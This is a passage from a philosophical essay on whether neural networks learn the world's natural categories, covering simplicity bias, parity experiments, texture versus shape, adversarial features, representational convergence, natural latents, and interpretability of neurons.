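The problem is less serious for Lewis's theory of content than it looks, because a word or desire can have an eligible content whether or not anyone can tell that it does. A defender can also point out that everyone who expects the next emerald to be green trusts some properties over others without proof. If the natural properties are just the ones that suit induction, then knowing which they are is no more mysterious than knowing anything about the future.

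Neither answer explains how a creature comes to respond to joints. Quine, Boyd and Kornblith offer an explanation that doesn't require the creature to recognise a joint as a joint. A bird that avoids a poisonous species of butterfly needs no idea that species are natural kinds. It is enough that the bird or some of its ancestors ate one and fell ill.

But anyone who accepts this explanation must also accept the screening-off argument for birds and people. If joints affect learners through ordinary causes, such as light, hunger, reward and the words of other people, then naturalness adds nothing to a complete account of those causes and the learner's brain. If they don't, no creature could be sensitive to joints at all. Gradient descent is in the same position as any other learner, and a robot's disadvantage is its narrower experience. The delivery robot has only ever met a blue door on the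 left, while a child sees blue things in every part of a room and is sometimes wrong about them.

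## How far can simplicity for a network depart from naturalness in the world?

Birds, children and robots all learn through ordinary causes such as light and reward, but what each finds easy to learn also depends on how it works. If networks found natural properties the easiest to learn, it would hardly matter that naturalness is not a separate cause. Checking whether they do requires a measure of how simple a rule is, but a rule's length, and so its simplicity, depends on the language it is written in.

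### The choice of language

The length of a rule's shortest program, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, varies with the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the variation. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every rule x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V, written in the language U, whose length is c. Any program in V will run in U if the interpreter comes first. The same interpreter works for every rule, so c doesn't depend on x.

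If the shortest program for a rule has a billion bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference. But a goal such as reaching the blue door is short, so the interpreter's length can determine which of two such goals is shorter. The theorem guarantees that two rules have the same order in both languages only if their lengths differ by more than the combined length of the two interpreters (one for each direction). Suppose each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, and in one language the blue-door goal takes 30 bits and the mixed goal 70. The difference is only 40 bits, well under 2,000, so the theorem allows another language to reverse the order.

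We can easily construct such a language from any existing one. In the new language, the one-digit program 0 carries out the mixed goal, and a program that begins with 1 does whatever its remaining digits did in the old language. The mixed goal now takes one bit, and every other rule takes at most one bit more than before. The new language is as general-purpose as the old one. But an interpreter that translates it into the old language has to contain the whole mixed goal, so the constant in the theorem includes the goal's complexity.

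Lewis's predicate F, which let one short sentence imply all of physics, relies on the same trick. Sider, in *Lewis on Naturalness*, quotes Lewis's conclusion that simplicity would then no longer compete with information, and every regularity would become a law. Lewis could exclude F by allowing only predicates for perfectly natural properties, but the theory of Kolmogorov complexity has no such restriction.

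In another of Sider's examples, an object's "schmass" is its mass if it has unit negative charge, and twice its mass otherwise. Anyone who knows an object's charge and schmass can work out its mass, so charge and schmass can express everything that charge and mass can. A network with sensors for charge and mass receives mass directly, while one with sensors for charge and schmass has to learn to halve the schmass reading unless the charge is unit negative. Mass is the more natural property according to physics, but schmass is simpler for the second network. In effect, a network's inputs are its basic vocabulary, and its layers determine how it can combine them.

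Sider also considers comparative naturalness vague and not objective, and prefers to start from the perfectly natural properties. If he is right, there is no exact distance between a network's ranking of properties and the world's, but the two rankings can still clearly differ in some cases.

Such cases might be rare. *Sometimes less is more* lists many rival definitions of simplicity and predicts that they will agree closely except on specially constructed functions. Teney and colleagues found that three measures, based on wave frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, rose and fell together across random networks. But they computed all three from the same grid of inputs, so the agreement between these measures is no evidence about a language with different basic terms, such as schmass.

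### An odd number of ones

Suppose a stairwell has seven switches, wired so that flipping any one of them turns the lamp on or off. If the lamp is off when all the switches are down, it is on exactly when an odd number of them are up. A network with a camera pointed at the lamp can tell from a few bright pixels whether it is on, but a network that receives only the switch positions has to compute whether the number of raised switches is odd, a function called parity.

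Parity is short in a language with "exclusive or", which is true of two inputs when exactly one of them is true. The rule joins the seven switches with six exclusive-ors and mentions each switch once. In disjunctive normal form (DNF), a rule has to be an OR of ANDs. With three switches a, b and c, the lamp is on if

- a is up and b and c are down, or
- b is up and a and c are down, or
- c is up and a and b are down, or
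- all three are up.

This rule has four clauses and twelve mentions of a switch. Every clause must include every switch, because flipping an omitted switch would change the lamp without changing whether the clause holds. Seven switches have 128 settings, and an odd number of switches are up in 64 of them, so the rule for seven switches needs 64 clauses with seven mentions each, a total of 448. For k switches, the total is k × 2^(k−1).

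Mingard notes that no function of seven bits needs more than 448 mentions if one may also negate the whole formula. Parity is therefore among the shortest rules in one notation but has the greatest possible length in DNF. The invariance theorem doesn't limit this gap, because DNF is not a general-purpose language and can't express an interpreter. The gap grows exponentially with the number of bits.

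Mingard built a small network to match the second notation. Its first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1, each hidden neuron acts as one AND clause, and the output neuron joins the clauses with OR, so the number of nonzero first-layer weights equals the number of mentions in the formula. The network had to learn whether k particular bits of a seven-bit input contained an odd number of ones, and it trained on at most 96 of the 128 possible inputs.

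| Bits that matter (k) | Mentions with exclusive-or | Mentions in DNF | Result on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | learned |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | learned |
| 6 | 6 | 192 | never better than chance |
| 7 | 7 | 448 | never better than chance |

The network's bias clearly follows the DNF column. With all seven bits, more training data even reduced accuracy on new inputs, probably because flipping any bit of an input reverses the right answer, so a network biased towards giving similar inputs similar answers is wrong more consistently as its training data grows. Penalizing nonzero weights, which strengthens the bias towards short DNF formulas, improved learning for up to four bits but not beyond.

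A general-purpose language can describe parity briefly. When the 128 outputs are listed in order, each block is followed by a copy with the zeros and ones swapped (0, then 01, then 0110, then 01101001), so a few lines of code can produce the whole list. But the bound on P(f) allows even such a function to be very improbable, and Mingard proves that this happens in the discrete network. For parity of all n bits, the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to the DNF length, n × 2^(n−1). DNF length doesn't fully predict probability either. When Mingard drew random weights 100 million times for four-bit functions, parities came up less often than other functions with equally long formulas.

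These results partly reflect how Mingard designed the network. Its weights can't change gradually, so he trained it by a guided random search instead of ordinary gradient descent. But a greedy method closer to gradient descent gave similar learning curves. Ordinary networks can do much better. In *Sometimes less is more*, a standard three-layer network received strings of 16 bits and had to learn which eight bits determined the parity. It learned this rule, which has 1,024 mentions in DNF, perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings.

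So a long DNF formula doesn't make a rule unlearnable, and this network was evidently biased toward parity over the vast number of patternless functions that also fit its examples. But parity is harder to learn than other rules that people can state in a sentence, and the difficulty rises steeply with the number of bits that matter.

### Other architectures rank the same rules differently

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes two parity rules, one easier for transformers to learn and the other easier for recurrent networks. A transformer can compare all positions of its input at once, while a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 30,000 strings of 40 bits.

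| Rule | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| odd number of ones among all 40 bits | struggled to fit even the training data | learned it easily |
| odd number of ones among 4 particular bits | learned it | memorised the training data, near chance on new strings |

An LSTM can compute the first rule by storing only whether the count so far is odd or even. The second rule also requires it to keep track of its place in the string. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that this may be why each architecture suits one of the tasks. They also show that transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity. Sensitivity is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. It is 1 for parity of all 40 bits, 0.1 for parity of four of them, and about 0.5 for a typical random function.

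Neither ranking is obviously closer to the world's. "All 40 bits" seems less arbitrary than a list of four positions, which favours the LSTM's ranking. But most outcomes that people care about depend on a few of the many things they could measure. In sentiment analysis, for example, where a model judges whether a review is favourable, the answer often depends on a handful of words.

The contrast did not always hold. With strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both rules. On two collections of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

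*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with plain feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once, without attention. Transformers did better when some labels were wrong, and feedforward networks did better on rules that involve many bits. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so these differences may not come from the architecture alone.

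Changing the activation function can reverse the usual preference for simple functions, even within one architecture. Teney and colleagues' automated search for better activation functions included tasks in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Ordinary networks often "grok" such tasks, meaning they fit the training examples long before they get new ones right. The delay disappeared with an activation function found by the search. Modular arithmetic is easy to state, so the delay seems to have come from a mismatch between the rule and the usual network.

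The same study gives reason to doubt that any one bias is the right one for images. The search that began at ReLU ended close to GeLU, but a search that began at a flat line found wavelike activation functions unlike those in common use. Networks with these functions classified images just as accurately. On photographs of house numbers, networks of equal measured complexity differed in accuracy, so two networks can be equally biased towards simplicity and still favour different functions.

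### Texture and shape

The evidence that people classify by shape and ImageNet networks classify by texture comes largely from an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's outline filled with the texture of a chair, and had people and networks classify them. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

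*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of that experiment. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture clue for a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

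Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images instead of setting two against each other. They showed 20 people 800 photographs in 16 categories, each for a fifth of a second. A smoothing filter reduced texture. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroyed the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts such as ears and wheels.

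A ResNet-50 network with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when the texture in images was reduced, and 83 per cent when the overall outline was removed. When the parts were broken up, it kept only 28 per cent, whereas people kept 76 per cent. With better training, the same architecture kept 62 per cent, and a newer convolutional network kept 65 per cent. Some other networks still depended heavily on the shapes of parts despite modern training.

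This makes the difference from people look smaller and easier to change than the original experiment suggested. An ear is also a better guide to what kind of animal it belongs to than a patch of fur. But the filter that Burgert and colleagues used to reduce texture left about half of it by their own measures, so the 80 per cent figure may understate how much the network relied on texture. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently.

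Their results in other fields suggest that texture is not always the wrong feature to use. Models for satellite images relied more on texture, and models for medical images more on colour. Texture may be what distinguishes a forest from a field when seen from above. If so, a network that uses it there is not ignoring a natural distinction in favour of a shortcut.

### Patterns that people cannot see

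Andrew Ilyas and colleagues described a stranger divergence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, very slightly until a trained network put it in a different category, chosen at random. They then relabelled the photograph with that category. To a person the result was nonsense, with obvious dogs labelled as ships.

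They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave each picture the label that came after its original one on the list, so what a person would see consistently pointed to a wrong answer. A network trained on this version was still right 44 per cent of the time. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with ships in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice them.

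Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input. This definition is as broad as Lewis's view that any class of things is a property, so these patterns can be features without being natural. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the patterns are something science could reliably investigate, or artefacts of the way networks process images.

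The paper that applied Quine's account to these features counted them as non-natural because people can't make sense of them. Lewis would not accept that reason, since he thought the colour of a quark was among the most natural properties, and people can't see that either. Buckner's question is better, and it suggests a test. A pattern that comes from the fine structure of fur or painted steel should survive a change of camera and help to predict other things about the object, unlike one that comes from how someone shrank the photographs or from the network's own pixel grid. Ilyas and colleagues' main test doesn't settle where the patterns come from, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

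### Questions that are easy for people

Recent language models have proved hard theorems and still make mistakes on questions that most people find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 18 models 544 questions, several times each. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

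The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

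Kelly and colleagues used a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They are also weak evidence that the models' categories differ from ours, because each of the five best models gave at least one correct answer in every family. This suggests an unreliable grasp of "mug without steam" more than the lack of one.

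*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much larger gap. Its tasks require looking over a picture carefully, for instance to count tangled loops or separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems. None of the six models solved any of the five tangled-loop problems. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may be out of date.

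Whether two pieces of string form one loop or two doesn't depend on who is looking, and it affects what happens when someone pulls on them. It is more plausibly a real division in the world than most things in a photograph, yet models that could write advanced software could not reliably detect it. What people find easy to see also differs from what is natural. They can easily follow a loop with their eyes, but they can't see at a glance whether a group of about a hundred dots has an odd number.

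### Which gaps more data can close

Some natural properties are complex for a network, as loops were for these models and the stairwell lamp is for a network that receives only switch positions. More data can help if it rules out the simpler rules. The feedforward network in *Sometimes less is more* went from learning parity on 16-bit strings to learning it on 22-bit strings when given ten times as many examples. That is a large step, because the number of ways to choose which half of the bits matter rises from 12,870 to 705,432.

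Transformers also needed more training steps to benefit from extra data. With the number of steps fixed, they did best when trained on 8,000 examples, and they failed on strings of more than 10 bits if every example was new. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, they reached 20 bits with 240,000 examples. A transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times the data for only twice as many steps, did worse than the original.

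Errors in the inputs can prevent extra data from helping at all. Suppose a safe opens only if three switches are all up, each switch is up half the time, and each sensor misreads its switch a quarter of the time. Even when all three sensors report "up", the chance that all three switches are up is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, so the best prediction is always that the safe stays shut. An ideal learner given unlimited data of this kind would predict "shut" every time, even after someone repaired the sensors.

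Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a similar problem in transformers. They trained the transformers on random functions of a few bits, with some input bits flipped but the labels correct. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new data with the same kind of errors but typically failed on clean inputs, which testing only on noisy data would not reveal. The function that predicts best from noisy inputs is usually simpler than the true one, so both the data and the transformers' own bias favored the simpler function.

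In other cases a gerrymandered property is easy for a network to learn. The two-sensor robot learned a mixture of colour and position that has no name, and training it on more corridors with the blue door on the left would not change that. Extra data can even make the problem worse, as when Marty and colleagues' networks switched from using a digit's shape to using an arbitrary set of watermarks. Data helps when it includes cases where the gerrymandered property gives the wrong answer.

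A memorised list of examples is about as gerrymandered as a rule can be, and whether preventing memorisation with fresh data helps a network depends on its architecture. *Sometimes less is more* describes a task with five easy clues, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one difficult clue that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both feedforward networks and transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but often failed to use the reliable clue when it involved ten or more bits. An endless supply of new examples, which makes memorisation impossible, improved the feedforward networks but often made the transformers worse, and the transformers never learned the reliable clue when it was very complex.

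Finally, a network may use properties that are natural at a level of description people don't use. Some of Ilyas and colleagues' invisible patterns may be examples, if they are more than artefacts. There is no reason to expect more photographs to remove this difference, because if fine patterns in fur really do distinguish cats from dogs, each new photograph is further evidence for them. A larger network may also be able to use more of these patterns. Training on images together with text brings networks closer to people, and such networks matched human behaviour most closely in Burgert and colleagues' tests. But this training moves networks towards human categories, which would take them further from the world's natural categories wherever the fine patterns are more natural.

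## Do different networks arrive at the same categories, and are they the world's own?

If fine patterns in fur really do distinguish cats from dogs, a network with a different architecture, trained on different photographs, should learn to use them too. Agreement between networks that differ in these ways would be evidence that the world's own divisions shape what they learn, though networks can also agree because they share data or a bias. The case for convergence draws both on experiments that compare trained networks and on mathematical arguments about the summaries of the world that any good predictor would need.

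### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of the world that produced them.

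A network represents an input as a vector, a list of numbers computed by one of its layers. Vectors from two networks may differ in length, and the order of their entries is arbitrary, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. If three of one network's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse are also among another network's ten, the photograph scores 0.3. The average over all photographs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model a set of Wikipedia images and the language model their captions, then checked whether each image's neighbours matched those of its caption.

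Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

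They suggest three causes for this agreement. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. They also think that simplicity bias grows with size and leads large models to the same simple solution. These causes have different implications for naturalness. If many tasks in one world leave only a few workable representations, the agreement is partly due to how the world is. If simplicity bias is the main cause, the agreement may show only that the networks share a bias.

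Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, in which every kind of sensor gives each event its own distinct reading. A learner trains to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For the best such learner, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)].

If thunder is eight times as likely near lightning as it is in general, their similarity is log 8. If a camera and a microphone each gave every event a distinct reading, both would preserve these probabilities, so learners trained on either would learn the same similarities.

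This result does not depend on vocabulary. A sensor that reports the time and whether a thing is grue or bleen carries the same information as one that reports the time and whether it is green or blue, so the ideal learner finds the same events similar with either. This partially answers Goodman, because similarity comes from which events occur together and not from the words used to describe them. But the result assumes a learner that reaches the optimum, and the earlier experiments on scale and rotation showed how much the encoding matters in ordinary training. Real sensors also lose information, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

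### Recalibrated and larger tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Several popular measures depend on the correlations between the entries of one network's vectors and those of the other's. For unrelated vectors with d₁ and d₂ entries, standardised and measured on n inputs, the expected sum of the squared covariances is d₁d₂/(n − 1), so longer vectors produce more accidental agreement. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

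To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images and recomputed the best match each time. They set a threshold τ at the score that random pairings would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. A raw score s above the threshold becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

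They then checked how closely each measure followed the ability of the language models, across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | the whole pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mutual nearest neighbours | which items are close to which | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

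As models became more capable, their representations grew more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that representations converge only on which items are neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that convergence had seemed limited to local relations because of the choice of measures. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on distances. You and colleagues built a global measure that does not compare distances between networks. For each network, it links the closest two items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until a single tree connects everything. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.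 After the same correction, this score also generally rose with the networks' ability. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, the trend flattened at both the local and global scales.

The size of the test set matters more for the question about categories. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million image–text pairs. Agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and on the single nearest from 0.058 to 0.001. With so many candidates, a vision model could match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matched the car's caption with a caption about the same make in any pose.

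Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept their agreement in the larger sets, so the task had not just become too hard for any two networks. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood was set at 1 per cent of all items, so that it grew with the set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

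*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. Its assessment of the evidence seems fair for broad categories, such as cars and lighthouses. But these categories are far from the perfectly natural properties, and they are also the ones people photograph and write captions about.

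### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads most capable learners, human or artificial, to use the same concepts. On this view, the concepts summarize the little information that distant parts of the world carry about each other. A learner needs that information to predict one part from another, whatever else it tracks.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as two batches of coin flips, and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

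- mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ);
- redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

Both conditions can hold approximately. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because every large chunk has the same temperature. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant one.

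A quantity can meet one condition and fail the other. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The exact bias mediates between the batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. But it isn't redundant, since a batch from a nearly fair coin determines the bias only to within about three percentage points either way. The median of a batch, which here records whether heads or tails came up more often, is nearly redundant, because the two batches give the same answer about 98 per cent of the time. But it doesn't mediate, since someone who knows only that heads came up more often in both batches would still learn a lot about the second from hearing that the first contained 900 heads.

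Now suppose the coin comes from a bag with only two types of coin, one landing heads 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. A thousand flips are enough to identify its type almost with certainty.

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| exact bias, when any bias is possible | yes | no |
| more heads or more tails, when any bias is possible | no | nearly |
| type of coin, when there are only two types | yes | very nearly |

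Only the type of coin in the last row comes close to being a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable, because the mediator must contain whatever the batches have in common, and that includes the redundant variable. Their theorem on translation follows from this result. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same observations. Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

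To see why nothing weaker is enough, suppose that Bob's latent variable is the complete record of the first batch. This odd choice does mediate between the two batches, because someone who has the whole record can learn nothing more about the first batch from the second. Alice can work out the type of coin from Bob's record, but not its exact bias, so her guarantee fails if her variable is the exact bias.

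The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observations, divide them into the same parts, and each have a latent variable that mediates between those parts. It guarantees that Alice's variable can be derived from Bob's, but Bob may also keep track of many things she has no concept for. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Even when one does, the theorem does not imply that gradient descent will find it, or that the translation will be easy to compute.

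Natural latents differ from Lewis's natural properties in a further way. If temperature is a natural latent, so is "schmemperature", which swaps 10 and 20 degrees and otherwise equals temperature, because each can be calculated from the other. The conditions for a natural latent determine what information a summary contains, but not which way of expressing it is natural. A preference for temperature over schmemperature has to come from something else, such as the simpler laws that use temperature or the learner's bias.

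### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Similarity scores describe whole sets of vectors, but many researchers would prefer a list of the individual concepts, or features, in a network. The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn much the same features. Researchers often make such lists with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors from a long dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. They then inspect the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it.

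In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity but shouldn't count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

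The language model stayed the same, so this mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the autoencoder, and no evidence that different networks have different concepts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the model's output. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group they can cover the same region of the space in each run, even though the autoencoder divides it differently, much as two surveyors could map the same field using axes that point in different directions.

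*PhysSAE* (2026) describes the same problem in networks trained to solve the equations of physics. The average similarity between matched dictionary entries was about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical directions. The measured concentration of causal influence, however, stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained. So a network's dictionary can fail to be unique even when the laws of physics govern its whole task. Comparing the regions that features span, or the few features that keep reappearing, is a more reliable way to search for shared categories than matching every entry.

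### The world, or what the networks have in common?

Critics of the convergence hypotheses accept that networks often agree but dispute the reason. They point out that people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions in the training data. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that record these and chose their resolution. On this view, networks converge on the statistics of the world at a human scale, as human instruments record it. Some of Huh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. CLIP models, which train on images and their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and the agreement fell after further training on ImageNet's labels.

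Shared design may also explain part of the agreement between networks. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from three families, all transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that current hardware favours some designs over others. But their 78 vision models varied in architecture, training objective and data. They also cite experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another with a simple trained connection. The joined network worked well even when one of the original networks had been trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, as one would expect if networks represent edges more similarly than kinds of object.

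Edge detectors also illustrate the problem of selective reporting. Like curve detectors, they are easy to recognise, and there are mathematical reasons to expect both in any efficient code for images. A researcher who finds the same edge detector in five networks will mention it, but may not even name an unfamiliar feature that appears in only one. Scores such as mutual nearest neighbours largely avoid this bias because they don't depend on anyone recognising a feature, and they show much less agreement between networks than galleries of matching features suggest.

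Defenders of natural abstractions reply that the world limits which summaries work for any learner. People chose to measure gases, but distant chunks of a gas would have temperature in common whatever people chose. A learner that used an arbitrary mixture of molecular speeds to predict one chunk from another would do badly. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible unless they had narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing the word.

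This reply is strong once the observations and their division into parts are settled, but the critics' best response is that someone has to settle them. Temperature summarizes large chunks of matter well at equilibrium, but it is a poor summary of a few molecules or an exploding gas. Physicists also use different descriptions at different scales, and these do not always fit into a single scheme. A learner that measured the world at another scale might need other summaries, which would be just as firmly based in the world. Naturalness would still have some influence on the network, but through one selection of data among many. This is consistent with the routes described earlier, by which the world's regularities get into data.

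The existing comparisons can't easily separate the two explanations, because every photograph reflects both human selection and the world's structure. A better experiment would train networks with different architectures on recordings that nobody had framed or labelled, perhaps from cameras drifting at sea, then test whether they sorted new objects the way networks trained on ordinary photographs do. If they did, shared human data would be a much weaker explanation.

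*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. A state that occurs with cats in the data also occurs with whatever usually appears alongside them, such as sofas, so two networks could converge on the same state without this settling whether it represents cats. The paper accepts the weaker claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. It suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to take into account how a network uses its representations in a task.

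### Neurons with one main job

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. Most of the field had thought for years that individual neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, and this neuron was a famous example because it responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

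In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's main figures, which come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks offshoots explain most of the apparent mixtures. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

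Other work also suggests this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as autoencoder features do. They used this finding to develop a method for tracing circuits, the connected components that produce a model's output, through its neurons.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as one concept. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. Goodman's problem applies here too. The number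 of words in a label is a poor guide to how many concepts it covers, since "grue" is a single word. A better reason to prefer "V-shape" to "cat's face or car front" is that it correctly covers the foxes and the pool tables, which the older label left out.

The architecture plausibly explains a clean match between neurons and concepts. The activation function changes each neuron's value separately, so rotating the vector of values before this step and rotating it back afterwards would generally change what the network computes. The directions of single neurons are therefore privileged, unlike the internal coordinates of an attention head that Singh could rotate without changing the function. In another design, the same concepts might lie along directions that match no neuron. The alignment of concepts with neurons is thus a fact about how networks store what they learn, since nothing in the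 world corresponds to a neuron's axis.

The concepts could still be natural, but being clean doesn't make them so. Cats' faces, car fronts and pool tables share a contour and very little else. Mowshowitz also quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. That is a single concept that a language model can easily learn from human writing, but it seems very unlikely to be a natural category. Clean neurons would support the claim about the world more strongly if networks with different architectures and data kept producing the same ones. Huh and colleagues cite one such result, the "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

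### Representing a category and aiming at it

If the strongest claims about convergence are true, every capable network has a clean, recognisable representation of "blue door". This would remove one way for training to fail, because a robot can't pursue blue doors if nothing in its network distinguishes them from other doors. But networks also represent many things they don't pursue. The delivery robot has to represent obstacles in order to avoid them, and a language model that continues crime novels has to represent the murderer's aims.

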